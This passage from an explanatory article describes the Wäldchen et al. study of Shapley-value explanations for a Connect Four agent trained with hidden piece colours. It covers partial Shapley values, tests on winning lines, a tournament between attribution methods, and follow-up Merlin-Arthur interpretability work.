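- PI-100 had up to 100% of the colours hidden.

The agents have no memory, so they can't recall a colour from an earlier turn. They also play without searching ahead, because the aim was to explain the network alone.

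### The cost in playing strength

Wäldchen and colleagues measured how well the agents play by matching them against a tree search, a program that simulates many continuations of the game before each move. Each agent played 1,000 games at each of three difficulty levels. The last column of the table is based on a single game between two perfect solvers, and shows how many of its 41 moves each agent would have chosen. The other agents extend the "original design", which comes from João Crespo's 2019 master's thesis.

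| Agent | Wins, 500 simulations | Wins, 1,000 simulations | Wins, 2,000 simulations | Solver's moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 92.0% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 38 |
| FI | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours clearly weakens the agent, and the gap widens against stronger opponents. PI-50 matched as many of the solver's moves as FI, but that was a single game, too small a sample to outweigh thousands of others. PI-50 still plays well enough that its creators couldn't beat it.

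Another test hid piece colours at random while the agents played. FI fell towards the level of random play because it had never learned what a hidden colour means. PI-50 also got worse as more colours were hidden, but it still did better than random play with every colour hidden.

### The agent's own output as the characteristic function

Let s be the position, s_S the same position with only the colours in S visible, and a* the agent's most likely move on the full board. The network has one output for its policy P and another for its state-value estimate V, so it defines two games:

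$$v_{\text{move}}(S)=P(a^*\mid s_S)\qquad\qquad v_{\text{estimate}}(S)=V(s_S)$$

Wäldchen and colleagues use the first, since the policy is what plays the game. Each value takes one run of the network.

Training an agent with hidden colours can give a coalition a different value than conditional filling does. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, an agent with missing features imitates the average of its usual behaviour over the states that match the visible ones. Suppose the agent would play column 3 in 60% of the positions that match the visible colours and column 5 in the other 40%. Conditional filling gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent trained with hidden colours has an incentive to make the best single guess, so it might play column 3 nearly every time. If the move to explain is column 5, the coalition is worth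 0.4 under conditional filling but would be worth close to 0 for the agent trained with hidden colours.

An advantage of the trained version is that v(S) describes the agent's actual behaviour. The scores are also harder to manipulate. A developer can alter an ordinary model's output on impossible inputs without anyone noticing, but hidden colours are part of normal play for PI-50, so a performance test could reveal the change. Fujii goes further and solves the game again for every set of visible features.

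### Partial Shapley values

PI-50 has never seen a board with most of its colours hidden, so an ordinary Shapley calculation would again rely on unfamiliar inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore leave out the coalitions that show too little. For a board with t pieces and a maximum hidden share h, they count a joining order for piece i only if enough pieces come before it:

$$\phi_i^{(h)}=\frac{1}{|\Pi_i|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_i}\Big[v\big(P(i,\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P(i,\pi)\big)\Big],\qquad \Pi_i=\big\{\pi:\ |P(i,\pi)|\ge(1-h)\,t\big\}$$

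As in the earlier formula, P(i, π) is the set of pieces before i. The paper's threshold is h·t, which equals the one used here only when h = 0.5, the value the paper mainly uses. At that value, piece i must join in the second half of the order.

Suppose there are 20 pieces on the board, and three of them form a line that the agent can complete. An ideal detector would always play the winning move when it sees all three colours and never otherwise. The other 17 pieces then score zero under every version.

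| Coalitions counted | Score of each piece in the line | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| At least half the colours shown | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| The same, divided by the number of all orders | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Partial Shapley values break the efficiency axiom because the scores no longer add up to the rise in v from 0 to 1. The last row follows the definition in the paper's appendix, which divides by all t! orders. Both versions rank the pieces in the same order. Wäldchen and colleagues show that symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom still hold, but without efficiency the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

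Beechey and colleagues object in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that a feature's importance may appear only when enough others are missing. Suppose a board has six pieces, and seeing any one of four of them is enough for the agent to choose its move. Any three pieces include at least one of those four, so once half the colours are visible, revealing another never changes the move. All six pieces therefore get a partial score of zero, whereas ordinary Shapley values would give 1/4 to each of the four. The objection is correct for PI-50, but it doesn't rule out the whole approach, because PI-100 has trained with every number of hidden colours and can supply ordinary Shapley values.

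Calculating even the partial values exactly would take too long, so Wäldchen and colleagues sample the orders. They want each estimate to be within ε = 0.01 of the true value with probability 1 − δ = 99%, and use Hoeffding's inequality to find the number of samples:

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 200}{0.0002}\approx 26{,}500$$

This formula assumes that the sampled quantity lies in a range of width 1. The probability of a move lies in such a range, but a marginal contribution can be anything from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. At that width, 26,500 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.02, and an error of 0.01 would take about 106,000. The figure of 26,500 also appears in the slides for the study's presentation at ICML 2022, the machine-learning conference that published the study. If every sample takes two runs of the network, a board with 20 pieces needs about a million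 runs.

### Finding the winning line

When the agent is about to win, there is a plausible correct answer to compare the scores with, which is rare in this field. The PI agents find a winning move 99% of the time. Wäldchen and colleagues let the agent play against itself and collected 500 final positions in which its confidence in the winning move was at least 90%. They used the three pieces that this move would complete into a line of four as the ground truth, and counted how many of them were among the three highest-scoring pieces. If the move completed more than one line, the ground truth included the pieces from every line.

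Partial Shapley values clearly contain information about the line, since they identified at least two correct pieces on at least 75% of the boards. On a board with 20 pieces and one line, choosing three pieces at random would do this about 5% of the time, or 18% of the time if the choice were limited to the agent's own ten pieces.

Counting every coalition made the results worse for both PI-50 and PI-100. A lack of training on boards with so many colours hidden could explain this for PI-50, but not for PI-100, which had seen such boards. When more than half the colours were hidden, PI-100's policy became essentially random in many positions. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that there is hardly a best move to learn with so little information. Training also rewarded spreading probability evenly over the moves, but this reward had a hundredth of the weight given to choosing good moves, which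 was too little to have much effect.

When too few colours are visible, the network seems to give the highest probability to one column, then to another when the visible colours change slightly, for no good reason. The Shapley average gives these swings the same weight as meaningful ones. If the agent instead gave each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 in these cases, revealing one more colour would add nothing to any score.

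With an ideal detector on a board with 20 pieces, the low-information coalitions make up half of the joining orders but supply only 11% of each line piece's ordinary Shapley value, because a line of three is seldom visible when most colours are hidden. Including them therefore adds a lot of noise and very little signal. A threshold that excludes them is sensible for explaining a winning move, but it could remove the only coalitions that matter for a move that depends on several interchangeable clues.

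### Whether the winning line is the right answer

The pieces that make a move a win under the rules may not be the same pieces that made the network choose it. For example, a move may complete the agent's own line and block the opponent's at the same time. A good agent would play there if it saw either set of three pieces, so accurate Shapley values would divide the credit among all six. The test would count only the agent's own three as correct, so a method would score lower for accurately attributing the network's choice.

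The agent may also guess, trying the winning move when it sees two pieces of a possible line and knows only that the third square is taken. Revealing the third colour then adds less than the ideal detector would suggest. Because the agent is highly confident, the line probably had a strong influence in most of the 500 positions. Researchers could check this directly by hiding the three colours, or swapping them to the opponent's, and seeing whether the agent still makes the move.

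Final positions are also the easiest kind to explain. Most moves prepare or avoid a threat several turns away, and no three pieces obviously explain them. A method that finds completed lines may do badly on these moves.

Even so, the comparison with other methods is uncomfortable for the Shapley value. Four faster methods did much better at finding the winning line:

- The gradient method measures how much a tiny change in each input would change the output.
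- GuidedBackprop is a variant of it that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back from layer to layer, using its own rules for dividing it.
- DeepShap, part of the SHAP software, also works backwards through the layers, comparing each one with a baseline.

None of the four methods has the guarantees of an exact Shapley calculation, and all of them can rely on inputs the agent has never encountered. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the deficit, since an error of 0.02 is small compared with the scores a line piece should get. A more likely reason is that the four methods start from the network's response to the full board, where the agent is most reliable, while partial Shapley values also average over boards with up to half the colours missing.

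Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that heuristic methods can have advantages over theoretically founded ones, and the evidence supports this for this network and these positions. The evidence doesn't count against the Shapley formula itself, which correctly averages whatever v it is given. It also doesn't show that DeepShap approximates the true Shapley values well, because DeepShap found more pieces than the sampled values did, and a good approximation should have found about as many.

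### A tournament between explanation methods

The second comparison uses Connect Four games between pairs of methods. On each turn, one method is applied to the whole board to score the piece colours for their influence on PI-50's most likely move. The half with the largest absolute scores stay visible. PI-50 then receives only those colours and samples a move from its policy. The other side does the same with a different method. If a method leaves out an important colour, the agent may miss a win or fail to block. In one illustrated position, PI-50 would have blocked a threat in the second column, but with the colours chosen by LRP it played elsewhere and allowed the opponent to win.

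The table shows some of the results that Wäldchen and colleagues presented at the conference. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win. Of the three new entries, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Deep Taylor is another method that passes relevance back through the layers. The third, Frank–Wolfe, is named after the optimisation algorithm it uses. It looks for a small set of colours that keeps the probability of the chosen move close to its value on the full board.

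| Colours chosen by | Against the full board | Against DeepShap | Against a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full board) | – | 73.7% | 93.5% |
| DeepShap | 26.3% | – | 87.1% |
| GuidedBackprop | 25.4% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 84.8% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 42.7% | 81.9% |
| Deep Taylor | 22.6% | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| LRP | 16.7% | 39.2% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.9% | 67.6% |
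| Chance (random half) | 6.5% | 13.0% | – |

DeepShap, GuidedBackprop and Frank–Wolfe led the tournament, with no meaningful difference between them. The standard deviations in the slides are mostly between one and three percentage points. Gradient, Deep Taylor and LRP formed a second group, and SmoothGrad came well behind. The tournament did not include sampled Shapley values, so it can't show how well they would have guided play. The illegal move rate was at most 6% in every pairing.

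The Frank–Wolfe method makes its search feasible by letting a colour be partly visible, which never happened during the agent's training. The agent sometimes chose a different move once the colours in the selected set had to be either fully visible or fully hidden.

### Whether helping the agent play measures explanation

Frank–Wolfe was generally worse than partial Shapley values at finding the winning line, yet it tied for first place in the tournament. When it searched for very small sets, it tended to find either all three pieces or none of them. Often the pieces it chose suggested the right move for a different reason. This is enough to win a game, because only the moves affect the result, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which pieces the agent had based its move on.

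A program could also do well in the tournament without explaining the network's moves. It could ignore the network and always reveal the colours of the pieces involved in the most dangerous threats. The agent would play well after seeing those colours, even though they had nothing to do with what determined the network's move on the full board.

The tournament can also penalise accurate explanations. If the agent is about to blunder, the colours that best account for its choice will lead it to blunder again, while a poor explanation may happen to lead it to a better move. Such cases should be uncommon with a strong agent, but PI-50 lost about half its games against the hardest tree search. A more direct test would count how often the agent repeats its full-board move when it sees only the selected colours, whether or not the move is good. This would avoid penalising accurate explanations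 of blunders, but it would still reward colours that lead the agent to the same move for a different reason.

A poor result is somewhat easier to interpret than a good one. SmoothGrad's selections beat random ones but lost heavily to all the others, so they often left out colours that the agent needed. This result applies only to the scores as the tournament used them. The tournament ignored their signs, so a colour that counted strongly against the move took up one of the visible places.

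A follow-up study, *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), examines a more serious version of the problem, in which the selector and the classifier learn together. Suppose sea and sky each appear as often in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands. The selector can learn to show the sea whenever the picture has a boat and the sky whenever it has an island. The classifier then gets every answer right because the selector's choice signals the class, even though the features themselves carry no information about it.

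PI-50 can't have learned a code like this, because it trained with colours hidden at random. But Frank–Wolfe searches for colours that make the trained network produce a particular output, so it can still exploit the network's quirks, much as the pixel search did with the bird.

### Agents without this training

The results describe PI-50, and it isn't clear how far they extend to an ordinary agent. FI plays better but can't provide a meaningful v(S), because hiding colours makes it play almost at random. Explaining FI would require training a replacement and explaining that instead. Štrumbelj and Kononenko raised the same objection to their own early method, which retrained a classifier on every subset of features. This objection doesn't apply if PI-50 is the agent people use, but then they have to accept its weaker play.

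The ranking of the methods may not carry over to other networks either. PI-50 has often received inputs with a zero in both colour grids, which means "colour unknown", but a zero has no such meaning for most networks. Methods that compare an input with a baseline of zeros could therefore do better on PI-50 than elsewhere. Researchers could check this by repeating the test of winning lines on FI, since DeepShap and the gradient methods don't need hidden colours.

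Connect Four is also unusually convenient. A random arrangement of pieces is often a possible position, as long as each side has the right number of pieces. In a photograph, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are so closely related that a network could infer randomly hidden ones from the rest, so hiding them would remove little information. The authors acknowledge in their slides that highly redundant, high-dimensional tasks would be difficult, and they recommend their approach mainly for evaluating attribution methods.

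### Proposed remedies and later work

Wäldchen and colleagues propose changing what the network learns, because its policy is erratic when the agent has little information. One option is Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward of each move instead of directly learning which move to choose. This target remains well defined when the agent sees almost nothing. With no colours visible, the best estimate is cautious, such as a 50% chance of winning. The researchers expect Q-learning to give more stable scores, even if the agent plays slightly worse.

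However, scores based on estimated reward would also credit a piece that improves every available move equally, like White's queen in the SARFA example. Subtracting the average estimate over all moves would remove this effect.

For classifiers, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer and training the model to prefer it to a wrong answer. Coalitions that show too little would then all produce the same output, and the noise in their marginal contributions would disappear. For games in which hidden information affects which moves are legal, a separate model of the rules could filter out illegal moves.

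The follow-up study keeps the "Don't know!" answer and adds an opponent. A classifier called Arthur receives features from one of two selectors, Merlin or Morgana, without knowing which. Merlin tries to help Arthur find the correct class, and Morgana tries to mislead him. If Arthur accepts the sea as a sign of a boat, Morgana can show him the sea from a picture of an island. Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to send a feature that distinguishes the classes.

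Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues use how often Merlin succeeds and how often Morgana fails to derive a lower bound on the information that Merlin's features carry about the class. This bound needs a correction for some data sets. In one of their examples, six pictures in the first class contain one fish each, all different, and a seventh contains six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures contain one of these fruits each, and the seventh contains all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so finding a particular fish in a picture gives no information about its class. Yet Merlin can use any fish to indicate the first class and any fruit to indicate the second, and Morgana can exploit this in only two of the 14 pictures. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework, using encoded concepts as the features.

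Researchers who explain game-playing agents with Shapley values still mostly start from an ordinary agent. *ReShap* defines v(S) by taking a trained policy and filling in the missing features conditionally on the known ones, and FastSVERL, from *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains a separate network to estimate v(S). Neither method affects how well the agent plays, but both explain an average over states rather than a decision the agent would make without the missing information. The recent work most similar to the Connect Four agent is EXPOSURE, whose playing network also handles partial states.
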